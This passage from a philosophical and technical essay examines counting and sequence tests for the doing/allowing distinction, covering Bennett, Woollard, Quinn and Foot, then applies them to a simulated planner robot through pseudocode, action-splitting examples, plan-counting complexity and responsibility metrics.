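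If each echo is exactly as specific as its original, and no two echoes overlap, the echoes together take up as much of the square as all the rescuing movements. But they take up only a tiny part of the region in which the vehicle crashes. Every kick has many near misses besides the one we paired it with, and the crash region also contains movements that look nothing like a rescue, such as lying down or making a daisy chain. The crash region is therefore far larger than the rescue region, so Agent allows the crash. In Push, the same argument gives the opposite result, because each successful push has its own echoes, such as a shove that misses the vehicle, and most of what Agent could do doesn't resemble pushing.

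The argument relies on a way of telling when two movements are equally specific. Bennett thought we have one because we can measure space and time objectively. Drifting north-east, give or take 1.5 degrees, at 5 miles an hour, give or take 1, is exactly as specific as drifting south-west at 7 miles an hour with the same margins. We couldn't do this with colours, because nobody knows whether "shocking pink" is as specific as "royal blue".

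### Measuring regions that contain infinitely many movements

Woollard, in *Most Ways I could Move*, thinks Bennett's general approach is right but his way of comparing regions fails. Bennett's measure works for an object drifting through space, but a human body has many parts that move in different ways. "He walks northwards" and "he moves his left leg forward at one centimetre a second" are both about movement, but there is no way to say which is more specific. Woollard uses the count to analyse the difference between acts and omissions, which she treats as separate from the difference between doing and allowing.

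Worse, the method can make the same two regions equal under one set of descriptions and unequal under another. "He moves his head vertically upwards" seems exactly as specific as "he moves his head vertically downwards", so the two should take up equal areas. But if we also describe what the rest of his body does, there may be many more ways for him to lower his head, such as crouching, kneeling or bowing, than to raise it.

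If we described every movement in a standard form that covered every respect in which movements can vary, a few dozen descriptions would no longer cover the ways of interposing the rock, and nobody could check that each echo was as specific as its original. We could be sure of a match only by pairing single points, one absolutely specific kick with one absolutely specific miss. With infinitely many points, this pairing would not show that the two sets are equal in extent, because infinite sets of very different extent can match one to one. For example, every real number can be paired with a different number between 0 and 1.

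Bennett later argued that the number of movements is finite, since a brain has finitely many neurons and each can be in finitely many relevant states. Woollard replies that analysing an everyday distinction shouldn't require a controversial theory of the brain. Even if a brain has finitely many states, how someone pushes a vehicle over several seconds depends on the whole sequence of those states, and there are infinitely many possible sequences unless time is discrete.

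Her replacement is to compare regions by how much it takes to cover them. Imagine two blots on a sheet of paper. Both contain infinitely many points, but if we cover them with small coins of the same size, the bigger blot needs more coins. To do this with movements we need a notion of distance between them, and Woollard constructs one from the muscles. Number the muscles that the agent controls directly from 1 to *N*. For each muscle *n*, let *f*ₙ(*t*) be its length at time *t* minus its length at the start. If a bicep begins at 8 units and has contracted to 4 after five seconds, its value at that time is −4. A whole movement *f* is then a list of *N* such functions, and the distance between two movements *f* and *g* is

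*d*(*f*, *g*) = √( Σₙ ∫ (*f*ₙ(*t*) − *g*ₙ(*t*))² d*t* )

At each instant we take the difference between the two movements in each muscle and square it. We add up the squares over all the muscles and the whole period, and take the root. An *r*-ball, which plays the part of a coin, is the set of all movements less than *r* away from a given one. Let *M*ᵣ(*S*) be the smallest number of *r*-balls that cover a region *S*. Then

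*S*₁ is bigger than *S*₂ if and only if there is some α > 0 such that *M*ᵣ(*S*₁) > *M*ᵣ(*S*₂) for every *r* between 0 and α.

Woollard proves that *M*ᵣ is always finite. Because muscles can stretch only a limited distance at a limited speed, some finite set of sample movements comes within *r* of every possible movement.

Suppose a machine's only moving part is a piston that snaps to some extension between 0 and 10 centimetres and holds it for one second. Each possible movement is then a single number, and the distance between two movements is the difference between their numbers. Any extension of 9 centimetres or more pushes a rock into the vehicle's path. The rescuing region therefore runs from 9 to 10, and the region that leaves the rock alone runs from 0 to just under 9. A ball of radius 0.4 is 0.8 centimetres across, so the rescuing region needs two balls to cover it and the other region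 needs 12. With a radius of 0.04, the numbers are 13 and 113. However small we make the balls, the region that leaves the rock alone needs more of them, so it is bigger.

We can't list the covering numbers for a human body, but Woollard's improvement on the echoes lets us compare them. If we take every way Agent could kick the rock into place and reduce the extension of certain leg muscles by the same amounts at the same moments, his foot always falls short. Shifting every movement equally leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the near misses need exactly as many balls as the kicks. (For the piston, subtracting 2 from each number turns the stretch from 9 to 10 into the stretch from 7 to 8.) Agent could also do things that are nowhere near a kick, and covering those takes more balls, so the region in which he leaves the rock alone is bigger.

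Woollard's construction answers an objection she says she heard countless times in conversation, that "most of the ways he could have moved" makes no sense. She doesn't suppose that anyone does this mathematics before judging a case. She thinks we see how a space of movements divides much as a dog catches a ball, without calculating. Her relation ranks two regions by size but doesn't state how much bigger one is. Bennett required an enormous disparity, whereas a bare majority is enough on Woollard's version, and this difference affects several of the objections.

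### Choosing a ruler

Pruss (2020), in *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, describes an agent who can move across flat ground in any direction at any speed up to a maximum. We can represent each velocity as an arrow from the centre of a disc whose radius is the maximum speed. Speeds up to half the maximum fill an inner disc with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area. Faster movements fill the other three quarters. Most of the available movements are therefore fast, so moving fast is the negative option and not moving fast is the positive one. If fast movement trips an alarm, someone who sprints merely allows it to sound, while someone who strolls makes it stay silent.

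Bennett could answer that three quarters of the movements is not nearly all of them, so his test gives no verdict here. But that answer doesn't help if the alarm responds to any speed above a tenth of the maximum. The slow movements then make up only 1% of the disc, and the runner counts as allowing the alarm to sound even by the strict standard.

The result also depends on how we measure the space of possible movements. In Bennett's illustration, drifting at 5 miles an hour and drifting at 7 are equally specific, given the same margins. On Pruss's disc, the patch for the faster movement is larger by a ratio of 7 to 5. If we measure as the illustration does, the faster half of the speeds takes up half the space, and speeds above a tenth of the maximum take up 90% of it. These results are milder, but it's hard to see what about doing and allowing could give us a reason to prefer one calculation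 over the other.

Bennett also doubted his way of measuring the space of possible movements. He considered making a proposition's share of the space depend on how probable it was, or on how difficult it would be to make true, but couldn't get either to work. His test classes the phone call that stops my accountant's payment to the village with Push, but it seems more natural to count the things I could do with my money, such as buying bonds, building a swimming pool or giving it to the village. Phoning the accountant and never sending money are then both ways of not giving it, while suing the villagers for money they would otherwise have had remains a doing. Bennett agreed that this was natural, but could find no general way to divide conduct into such kinds without already relying on moral judgements.

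### Harm by keeping still

The most common objection to the count concerns agents who don't move at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases from Warren Quinn. In one, Henry is in a room with dust in the air. If he keeps completely still, the dust will settle and close a tiny electric circuit, setting off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement would keep the circuit open and save Bill, so if Henry keeps still, the test implies that he does the harm, although he seems only to allow it. In the other case, the bomb has a motion detector, and Bill lives only if Henry keeps completely still. Nearly everything Henry could do leads to Bill's death, so if he waves an arm, the test implies that he merely allows the death, although he seems to kill Bill.

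Our moral judgements match the ordinary classification. Quinn points out that Henry may stay still in the dusty room if that is necessary to save five other people, but may not set off the motion detector to save them.

Bennett disagrees with critics who conclude that nobody can do anything by doing nothing. In his counterexample, Agent finds himself sitting on Patient's chest. Any movement will let her breathe, but she will suffocate if he stays still. If he deliberately sits still until she is dead, he has surely killed her. Bennett also explains why people might misjudge the dust case. Keeping still is nearly always one of many ways of failing to affect things, and it takes work to construct a case where it is almost the only way to bring about an important result. People learn that stillness usually goes with allowing, and may then apply that rule where it doesn't hold.

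He adds that the judgement weakens if Henry finds it hard to keep still. Suppose Henry has a terrible itch and strains not to move because he wants the explosion. Then Donagan's comparison with a passive agent also makes Henry the doer, and Bennett expects readers to feel that Henry is bringing the explosion about.

The chest case refutes the slogan, but it doesn't show that Bennett is right about the dust. Agent's weight stops Patient breathing, but Henry's body does nothing to the dust. Someone could therefore accept that sitting still on a person's chest is killing and still deny that Henry kills Bill. The motion detector is harder for Bennett. His test and Donagan's disagree here, since the bomb would not go off if Henry slumped motionless in his chair, so Bennett would expect our judgement to be unsteady. But we judge without hesitation that someone who waves his arm and blows up Bill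 has killed him. An explanation of why people wrongly associate stillness with allowing might account for a hesitant judgement, but not for this one.

### Sassan and Baxter

Howard-Snyder, whose Franz and Hans case was a problem for the passive baseline, has a similar case against the counting test. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an assassin, Sassan, is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching from across the street and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this and could turn his gun on Baxter, but he shoots Victor, who dies at once.

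Baxter's readiness to shoot belongs to E, the facts about the surroundings. Given those facts, Victor will die almost whatever Sassan does. If Sassan scratched his ear or went home, Baxter would fire. The weakest fact about Sassan's conduct that guarantees the death is that he did not stop Baxter, which is a negative fact. So the test implies that Sassan, who shot Victor dead, merely allowed him to die.

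Bennett replied by describing the upshot more finely, as Victor's dying at a particular time, or no later than that time. If Sassan had held his fire, Baxter would have needed a moment to react, and Victor would have died a little later. Most of Sassan's possible movements would therefore not have led to Victor's death at that time, so he counts as having done it. But if we change the story so that Baxter would fire at exactly the same instant, perhaps because Victor is exposed for only a fraction of a second, the finer description makes no difference.

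We could refine the description of the upshot further, to Victor's death from a bullet out of Sassan's gun. Few of the ways Sassan could have moved would lead to that, so the count gives the right answer. But this description already includes the fact that Sassan killed Victor, so the counting adds nothing.

Woollard's version handles this better. She starts from the fact about the agent's conduct because of which the upshot occurred, and asks whether most of the agent's possible movements would have made that fact true. This may not be the weakest fact that would guarantee the upshot. Victor died because Sassan shot him, and very few of the ways Sassan could have moved would have amounted to shooting Victor. The fact is therefore positive, and Sassan killed Victor whatever Baxter would have done. The drawback is that somebody has to identify the relevant fact before counting. Woollard relies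 on our intuitive ability to do this, although following the bullet from the gun to Victor would be more explicit.

### The nearly paralysed patient

The count depends on what the particular agent can do. Bennett noted that a region that looks small might contain almost every movement available to someone with a severe disability, so his test has to examine both sides of the line.

Woollard describes a patient who can only leave his finger where it is, press it down, or press it down further. Either press sets off a button that calls the nurse. Because two of his three possible movements lead to the nurse being called, counting movements seems to imply that he only allows this when he presses the button, although intuitively he does it. Woollard suggests resolving the problem by looking at what makes a movement count as possible.

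It isn't easy to see how that would work. We could count the movements of an ordinary human body, very few of which press the button. This would give the right result for the patient, but the count would no longer be about what he could have done, and in other cases it might give him options he never had. We could instead apply Bennett's strict standard, under which two out of three is not an overwhelming majority and the test gives no verdict. But the patient who presses the button clearly calls the nurse, so giving no verdict is also wrong. The difficulty arises for any agent with few available movements, and it gets worse if the list includes several versions of the same movement.

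### Why the count carries no moral weight

If Bennett's test draws the line in the right place, the doctrine of doing and allowing claims that moving in a way that leads to someone's death is harder to justify when few other movements would have led to it, and easier when many would. Bennett thought this was obviously false, because the number of other things a person could have done with the same result has no bearing on how bad it was to do what he did. He used the term "neutrality thesis" for the view that the distinction between doing and allowing makes no moral difference in itself.

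He then tried to extend the thesis from his own technical distinction to killing and letting die. He set aside cases in which the probability of death is low, and cases that people describe both ways, such as unplugging a respirator. The rest of the argument has four steps:

- Letting someone die is conduct on the negative side of the line with some further features, such as knowing about the danger or having some responsibility for the victim. These make it worse, if anything, so letting die is no better than bare negative relevance to a death.
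- By the neutrality thesis, negative relevance to a death is no better than positive relevance.
- Killing is positive relevance to a death with two features added: no other agent intervenes, and the death doesn't depend on a series of coincidences. Neither makes it worse. Nobody escapes blame by having hired the murderer, and if I drown an angler by kicking a rock that starts a landslide, my conduct is no better because the landslide also needed a well-timed clap of thunder. So positive relevance is no better than killing.
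- Letting die is therefore no better than killing, other things being equal.

Other things are usually not equal, and the count can explain why. A positive order confines your behaviour to a small region of the space, where every movement may be painful or expensive, while a negative order only requires you to keep out of a small region. Bennett compares this to the difference between being banished to Liechtenstein and being banished from it. So preventing harm tends to be harder than avoiding doing it, and people who let harm happen often have the excuse that helping would have required a large sacrifice. They are also less likely to have known what was at stake. If a woman dies in a fire because nobody happened to telephone and wake her at midnight, we all in that sense failed to save her, but none of us had any reason to call.

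Bennett calls a fact a signpost when it is relevant only as evidence of something else that matters. When my neighbours' car is in their drive, I have a reason not to play loud music with the windows open, but only because the car is evidence that they are at home. Similarly, in some cases the fact that someone merely allowed a harm matters only as evidence that the harm was hard to avoid or foresee.

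Neutrality may seem to imply that we are all as bad as murderers, since we let so many people die. Bennett replied that we may give extra weight to our own interests and those of people close to us, so we can be excused when preventing a death would require a large enough sacrifice. But he accepted that the same excuse then covers doing harm as well as allowing it. If I may keep my money because giving it to the village would ruin my career, then, other things being equal, I may also prevent the village from getting money when that is the only way to save my career. Many people will find this harder to believe than the claim that letting die is as bad as killing.

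He tried to make it more believable with two versions of the story about the well. In one, I decline to give the village a tenth of my income. In the other, I go to court to get money from a trust fund that would otherwise pay for the well, because I need it to make up for an equal loss of income. He invites readers to vary how much the money matters to me and how much the well matters to the village, in the same way in both stories, and expects their judgements to change at the same points.

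Some philosophers would reply that positive relevance matters when it combines with other facts to violate a right. Bennett was willing to grant that people have a right not to be killed but no equally extensive right to be saved. But each violation of a right has a matching case, which he called its dual, that differs only in that the agent's relevance is negative. He asked why the violation should be worse than its dual, and reported that he knew of no theorist of rights who had tried to explain it.

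Another objection is that if the difference between doing and allowing harm matters, and the number of alternative movements obviously doesn't, then perhaps the count fails to capture the distinction people care about. Bennett took this possibility seriously. When he replaced the lawsuit with the phone call to the accountant, nobody saw any moral difference between making the call and simply not giving. He found this result suspiciously easy to get, and admitted that whether the distinction is obviously neutral depends on measuring the behaviour space his way.

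### What a careful agent would notice

Woollard (2010) argues in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement* that even Bennett's distinction has some moral importance. She chose his analysis as a hard case because philosophers widely agree that the difference it describes is morally irrelevant. Her argument concerns a duty to reason, before acting, in a way that responds to possible harm to others, which she calls the deliberative requirement. Someone who backs his car out of the drive without checking for pedestrians has failed in this duty, even if there are no pedestrians.

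The requirement must have limits, because nobody can take account of every foreseeable harm. Similarly, you know the common English words with *w* as their fourth letter, and could check any one of them, but you couldn't think of them all. So the requirement covers only salient harms, meaning those that a person of normal abilities would notice by taking reasonable care. For a fact to be salient, it's not enough that it is important. It also needs some feature that makes it easy to notice.

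Woollard proposes that an unintended by-product of a plan is easy to notice when it would occur if the agent carried out the plan and would not occur if the agent didn't. If I am wondering whether to drive to campus, I think of the petrol, because I will use it if I drive and won't if I don't. It doesn't matter that I could also waste the petrol by pouring it on the ground.

Suppose that Agent plans to run along the cliff path to keep fit. In one case, he will knock an unbraked vehicle over the edge as he passes. In the other, a vehicle is already rolling, and if he keeps running he won't stop to put a rock in its way. Divide his behaviour space into 100 equal parts, two of which are ways of running along the path. In the first case, let three parts lead to the crash, including both ways of running. The vehicle is safe in 97 of the 98 ways of not running, so it is natural to conclude that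 it wouldn't crash if he didn't run. In the second case, let 97 parts lead to the crash, again including both ways of running. Then 95 of the 98 ways of not running also lead to the crash, so it isn't true that the vehicle would be safe if he didn't run. Only the harm that Agent would do has the feature that makes harm easy to notice. So if he gives no thought to the vehicle, he has failed in his duty to deliberate in the first case but normally not in the second.

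The argument infers what would happen if Agent didn't run from what would happen on most of his alternatives, and these can differ. If he would otherwise have cycled along the same path, the vehicle would still have gone over the edge, even though it would not have done so on most of his other options. The claim about what people notice is also psychological, and Woollard says that a philosopher can't prove it, although an experimenter might. She considers the rival hypothesis that we notice how a plan differs from some specific alternative, such as walking to campus, and replies that giving up the plan should always be one of the alternatives we consider.

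Her conclusion applies only to harm that is a by-product, since people notice the harms they aim at or use as means whether they do them or allow them. It holds by default and can fail, for example when a child lies bleeding beside the path and the runner can't help noticing. It also concerns only the agent's thinking. Woollard doesn't claim to have shown that doing harm is itself worse than allowing it, so Bennett could accept the argument without giving up the neutrality thesis. He already held that the kind of relevance is evidence of what an agent could have been expected to know. Woollard adds that this connection follows from the structure of the behaviour space together with the limits of human attention. If an agent could check every consequence of everything it might do, her argument would give it no reason to treat the two vehicles differently.

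## Running the counting test over a planner's actions

A planner already has a finite list of actions, so it can run Bennett's test without measuring a space of movements. It tries each action in a simulator, works out the share *s* of actions that lead to the upshot, and compares that share with one half:

```
fatal = 0
for each available action a:
    simulate a from the current state, then no-ops until time t
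    if the upshot has occurred by t:  fatal = fatal + 1
s = fatal / number of available actions
s > 1/2: allowing    s < 1/2: doing    s = 1/2: no verdict
```

Here *t* is the time at which the upshot actually occurred. If *s* = 1, the upshot would have occurred whatever the agent did, so the question of doing or allowing doesn't arise. The cut-off at one half follows Woollard, who requires only a bare majority. Bennett requires an enormous disparity, which a programmer could encode by returning "allowing" at 95% or above, "doing" at 5% or below, and no verdict in between.

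In version A of the pump case, working the pump is the only action that keeps the water down, and the other 19 drown the worker. So *s* = 0.95 and the robot allows his death. In versions B, C and D, only the withdrawal is fatal, so *s* = 0.05 and the robot does the harm. We got the same verdicts by comparing the robot with one that goes inert at the moment of withdrawal, and again it makes no difference who owns the pump.

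Setting *t* to the time of the actual drowning handles both version A and version D, although in version D the program still has to assume that the robot does nothing until the water comes. If the program instead checked whether the worker drowns before the crew arrives, then in version A pumping now and doing nothing afterwards would only postpone his death by a step. All 20 actions would be fatal, and the robot's choice would seem to make no difference. If the program checked only one step ahead, it would miss the removal in version D, as the stepwise baseline did.

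### Splitting an action

A modeller can list the same robot's actions in many ways. Modellers often write an action as a template with parameters and let the software fill in the values. Suppose the template for switching off the pump has two parameters, which of two grippers to use and which of ten speeds to move at. The planner now has 20 ways to switch off the pump, plus the same 19 other actions. In version B, 20 of the 39 actions drown the worker, so *s* = 0.51 and the robot counts as merely allowing his death, even though the robot, the pump and the flood are unchanged.

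With *k* variants of switching off, *s* = *k*/(*k* + 19). It reaches one half at 19 variants and 95% at 361, so the stricter standard only delays the reversal. Splitting an action also works in the other direction. If we split "work the pump" in version A into 20 variants, only 19 of the 39 actions are fatal, and a robot that stops pumping counts as doing the harm. Treating the pumping as an automatic routine has the same effect here as it had on the passive baseline, because cancelling it is then one action in 20, provided the others leave it running.

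### Counting whole plans

Many harms take several actions to bring about, so one might count plans instead of actions. In version B, suppose the crew is *n* steps away and the upshot is that the worker drowns before the crew arrives. At each step, one of the 20 actions switches off the pump. Of the 20ⁿ possible plans, 19ⁿ never switch off the pump, so the fatal share is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Steps | Version B: share of plans in which the worker drowns | Stayback: share of plans in which the vehicle crashes |
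|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 77% |
| 13 | 49% | 51% |
| 14 | 51% | 49% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

When plans are 14 or more steps long, a robot that switches off the pump at the first step counts as allowing the death, because most of its possible plans would have drowned the worker at some point. In version A, only one 14-step plan in 20¹⁴ keeps him alive, so both versions count as allowing the death.

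The last column supposes that Stayback's vehicle takes *n* steps to reach the cliff, and that at each step one action in 20 would put the rock in its way. A plan saves the vehicle if it includes that action at any step, so the share of plans that end in a crash is 0.95ⁿ. With 14 steps or more, that share is below half, so someone who watches the vehicle roll all the way down counts as having done the damage. Each further step gives him another chance to help and makes him count more clearly as a doer.

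### Short lists

A robot version of Woollard's nearly paralysed patient has only three actions: a no-op, pressing the pump's off switch and pulling out its plug. Two of the three are fatal, so *s* = 0.67 and pressing the switch counts as allowing the death. If the robot had 17 more actions, all harmless, *s* would be 0.10 and pressing the same switch would count as doing harm. Under this test, a breakdown that removed those 17 actions would therefore change the act from killing to letting die.

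Some planners also shorten the list by discarding actions that are causally irrelevant to the goal. Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025) switched off a default optimisation of this kind for their experiments in *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* because it removes valid plans. If a planner discarded every action in version B that doesn't affect the pump, but kept the no-op, *s* would be exactly one half.

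We also need to decide which actions were available. In *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026) count an alternative as available to a person only if she could have carried out a sequence of actions leading to it, given what she could observe, what she was permitted to do and what resources she had. In their example, an alarm gives her too little time to abort a process, but in a structural causal model we can still set "she aborts" to true by hand and conclude that she could have prevented the accident. A counting test needs a rule like theirs to keep impossible actions off the list. But the rule shortens the list, and the count is least reliable when the list is short.

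### What the repairs cost

Measuring movements instead of counting actions would solve the splitting problem. The 20 ways of switching off the pump are parts of one region of the behaviour space, and on Woollard's measure dividing a region doesn't make it bigger. The planner would then need a model of how each joint moves during each action, and someone would have to choose how to measure the size of a region. Pruss's disc example shows that this choice can decide the verdict. Many of a planner's actions also aren't movements. If the robot switches off the pump by radio, its body may do exactly what it does during a no-op, so the fatal option has no region of its own to measure. Nor does the measure help the robot with three actions, if those are the only ways it can move.

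Another option is to weight the actions. Giving each of the 20 variants a twentieth of the weight of "switch off" restores the original verdict, but then someone has to decide which items on the list are really one action. A program could do this by merging actions that lead to the same state, but that fails if the model records which gripper the robot used, because the variants then lead to different states. Merging actions by whether the worker survives merges too much, because it always leaves two groups and so a tie.

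The weights could instead be the probabilities with which the robot's own policy chooses each action. A robot that switches off the pump nine times in ten would then have *s* = 0.9, so the test would classify its killing as allowing a death, and would do so more clearly the more reliably the robot killed.

We might do without weights by asking only whether some or all of the alternatives would have avoided the harm, but splitting an action into variants upsets this rule even more easily than the majority count. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) suggests that such yes-or-no verdicts depend on which alternatives are possible and not on how we weight them. We might say that the robot does the harm if every alternative would have saved the worker, and allows it if only some would. This gives the expected verdicts on all four versions. But once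 the planner has two ways of switching off the pump, each is a fatal alternative to the other, so version B becomes a case of allowing harm. It took 20 variants to upset the majority count.

Counting single steps removes the horizon problem, but it misses harms and rescues that take several steps. Suppose saving a drowning man takes three successive actions: fetching a rope, tying it and throwing it. No single action followed by no-ops saves him, so *s* = 1 at the first step, and a robot that ignores him counts as neither doing nor allowing harm.

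When a harm builds up over several steps, we also have to choose which step to test. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), which is about several agents acting in turn, holds an agent responsible for seeing to a harm if its action eliminated the last possibility of a harmless outcome. This rule picks out a definite step, but not always the right one for the counting test. Suppose a robot hoists a crate above a worker, and the crate will fall unless the robot holds it at every step. At the next step the robot lets go, and the crate kills the worker. Letting go eliminates the last possibility of a harmless outcome, but 19 of the robot's 20 actions at that step would have dropped the crate, so the robot counts as allowing the death. If we instead test the hoisting step and assume no-ops after it, only 1 of the 20 actions leads to the death, so the robot counts as doing the harm.

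### How hard it is to count plans

Counting single actions takes little compute, since 20 actions take 20 simulations. Counting whole plans can take much more, because a model with *k* true-or-false facts can have 2ᵏ states. The pump case has a formula only because every step offers the same choice with the same results.

To count fatal plans, we can make the worker's death the planner's goal. Speck and colleagues report that counting the plans up to a given length is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions that are each easy to check, and a complete problem is as hard as any in its class. They also prove that deciding whether a property holds in exactly a given share of the plans is complete for a related class, C₌P, which they describe as harder still.

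The counting test checks whether more than half of the plans are fatal. Questions of this form belong to the complexity class PP. As *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) defines the class, the answer to a PP problem is yes if a computation that branches at every choice accepts on more branches than it rejects. Here each branch is a plan, and it accepts if the worker drowns.

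Deciding whether more than half of the robot's plans are fatal can be as hard as any problem in PP. Suppose the robot has two actions at each step, one making a new fact true and the other leaving it false, and the worker drowns at the end if some logical formula about those facts holds. More than half of the plans are then fatal exactly when more than half of the ways of assigning true and false satisfy the formula, and deciding that is a standard PP-complete problem. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* has a matching result that, for compactly written models, it is PP-complete to decide whether a given plan is likely enough to reach its goal. Since PP includes every co-NP problem, counting whole plans is in the worst case at least as hard as checking the do-no-harm rule of Lindner and colleagues.

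Some large counts are manageable in practice. Speck and colleagues built a tool, Planalyst, that turns a planning problem into a logical formula with one solution per plan, then compiles the formula into a form whose solutions can be counted quickly. They tested it on 1,094 benchmark problems, with 30 minutes for each. When they allowed plans up to one and a half times the best known length, Planalyst counted the plans for 170 problems, some of which had more than 10²¹ plans. The better of two planners that list plans one by one managed 112. Planalyst still left about five problems in six uncounted. Also, only the agent's actions change the world in these problems, so a modeller would first have to rewrite the floodwater as something the planner does.

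A programmer who doesn't need the exact share can estimate it by sampling plans at random. A sample of a thousand plans gives an estimate within about three percentage points of the true share 19 times in 20. That is easily enough to distinguish 5% from 95%, but not to reliably distinguish 49% from 51%, the shares at 13 and 14 steps, between which the majority verdict changes.

### The nearest published systems

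Nobody appears to have published a system that separates doing from allowing by counting the agent's own options. The closest relative counts the other party's. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, place agents on a grid where each can stay put or move one to four squares in any of four directions, 17 actions in all. They count how many of those moves agent *j* could make without a collision, first if agent *i* had made the move that a norm prescribes, then given what *i* actually did. The score is

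(*n*_norm − *n*_actual) / *n*_norm

In their example, two agents share a lane and the norm is to stay put. If agent 1 stays put, agent 2 has six safe moves. If agent 1 steps towards it, agent 2 has five, so agent 1 scores 1/6, or 0.17.

If we counted a move as safe when the worker survives it, the pump robot would score 1 in all four versions under a norm of keeping the pump going. Under a norm that prescribed the withdrawal, it would score 0, because an agent that follows the norm always scores 0. The robot's score therefore depends entirely on the norm, much as the result in the golf-club cases depends on the default action. The metric also has the same problem as in the case of Franz and Hans. When two agents both drive at a third standing between them, each scores 0, because the other would have hit the victim anyway. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility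 Gaps* (2026) extends the metric to groups.

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure a volume instead of counting actions. They divide the possible accelerations into cells by magnitude and direction and give every cell the same volume, so their measure matches Bennett's drifting illustration, not Pruss's disc.

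Planning research has formal definitions of making something happen and letting it happen, but they use "every" and "some" rather than counts. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, call an agent actively responsible for an outcome if, given the agent's plan, the outcome occurs whatever the other agents do, and some joint plan would have avoided it. The agent is passively responsible if the outcome occurred and the agent could have avoided it by changing its own plan while the others kept to theirs. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) extends both definitions from fixed plans to strategies. Splitting one of the robot's actions into variants with the same results doesn't affect either definition. But the robot at the pump is the only agent, so its plan alone settles what happens, and it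 is both actively and passively responsible in every version, as is Agent in Stayback.

Responsibility can also be measured by degree. *Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2024) builds on the same two notions with measures based on probability and on entropy. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides responsibility among agents with the Shapley value, a standard way of sharing a joint result by averaging what each participant adds. In its example, two cars meet on a snowy road and neither brakes. Braking would have stopped one with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so there is 0.88 of responsibility to share. The car more likely to stop gets 0.64 and the other 0.24. The robot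 at the pump has no other agent to share with, so its degree of responsibility is 1 whether it stops pumping or switches the pump off.

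## Tracing the harmful sequence

The passive baseline and the counting test both classify conduct by what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. That is why Baxter, who never fires, can change their verdict on Sassan. Foot started from what actually happened. She observed that we think of a particular effect as the result of a particular sequence, as when a coroner's verdict names what someone died of. Once we have picked out the chain of events that led to a death, we can ask how the agent was related to it. Foot ended up with four possible relations:

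- An agent *initiates* a sequence by setting it going, as Agent does in Push.
- An agent *sustains* a sequence by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped.
- An agent *enables* a sequence by removing an obstacle that would have held it back, as Agent does in Kick.
- An agent *forbears to prevent* a sequence by leaving it alone when it is already in train and the agent could have stopped it, as Agent does in Stayback.

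Foot counted initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing to prevent as allowing it. In 1984 she proposed identifying the fatal sequence and asking who initiated it. She added sustaining in a footnote a year later, saying that an agent who keeps a sequence going when it would otherwise stop initiates a new stage of it. The distinction between doing and allowing doesn't depend on whether the agent moves. The kicker moves but only enables, while the actor who stays at home initiates a very short sequence that ends in a spoiled performance.

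### From threats to sequences

People often simplify Foot's view to the claim that an agent allows a harm if the victim was already under threat of it, and does the harm if the agent created the threat. Woollard's *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008) starts from this version and corrects it in stages.

Kagan described a king who stops his queen from choking and, at the same moment, stabs her in the thigh. She already faced a threat far worse than a flesh wound, but the king still stabbed her and didn't just allow her to be hurt. So the existing threat must be of the very harm we are classifying. We also can't classify harms by adding up the victim's gains and losses. If the default is that the king does nothing, Richens and colleagues' formula gives zero harm, because the queen would have choked to death.

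We then need to know when two harms are the same. Woollard suggests that they are the same if they make the same facts about the victim's situation true. Being stabbed in the knee is a different harm from being stabbed in the foot, but being stabbed by Alan is the same harm as being stabbed by Bryan, unless the wounds differ.

The next repair concerns agents who join a sequence that somebody or something else started. In Woollard's case *Rock*, a rockslide has sent a rock rolling down a tunnel towards a fork. Victim is trapped in one branch and the other is empty. Jones reaches through a hole above the fork and pushes the rock into Victim's branch. The rock might have crushed Victim anyway, but Jones did more than fail to stop it or clear its way. He sustained the fatal sequence by moving it forward, and sustaining a sequence has to count as doing harm.

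Woollard's revised test is that an agent does a harm by initiating or sustaining the sequence that leads to it, and allows the harm if it results from a sequence that the agent merely enables or forbears to prevent. On this test, Sassan does harm. Before Sassan fired, Victor was already under threat of exactly the same harm, because Baxter's bullet would have killed him at the same moment with the same wounds. But the only sequence that took place runs from Sassan's pulling the trigger to the bullet hitting Victor to Victor's death, and Sassan initiated it. We don't have to describe the death more finely, as Bennett did, and it doesn't matter how quick Baxter is.

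Foot's test still needs an account of what initiating and sustaining have in common. The common feature can't be that the harm depends on the agent, because a harm that someone allows usually depends on that person too. Bennett took Foot to mean that a threat is independent of the agent if the outcome is probable given the non-human facts and given that the agent will not exercise any agency. On that reading, her test becomes the comparison with a passive agent, which counts Kick as doing harm. Woollard rejects the reading because Kick is a case of enabling, which Foot counted as allowing harm.

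Her own view is that an agent who initiates or sustains a sequence is part of it. In her diagram of Push, the chain leading to the crash includes Agent's push. In her diagrams of Stayback and Kick, the chain runs from the rolling vehicle to the cliff, and Agent's conduct is off to one side, connected only to a rock that could have blocked the chain but didn't. An agent can therefore decide whether a sequence continues without being part of it.

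### Quinn's most direct contribution

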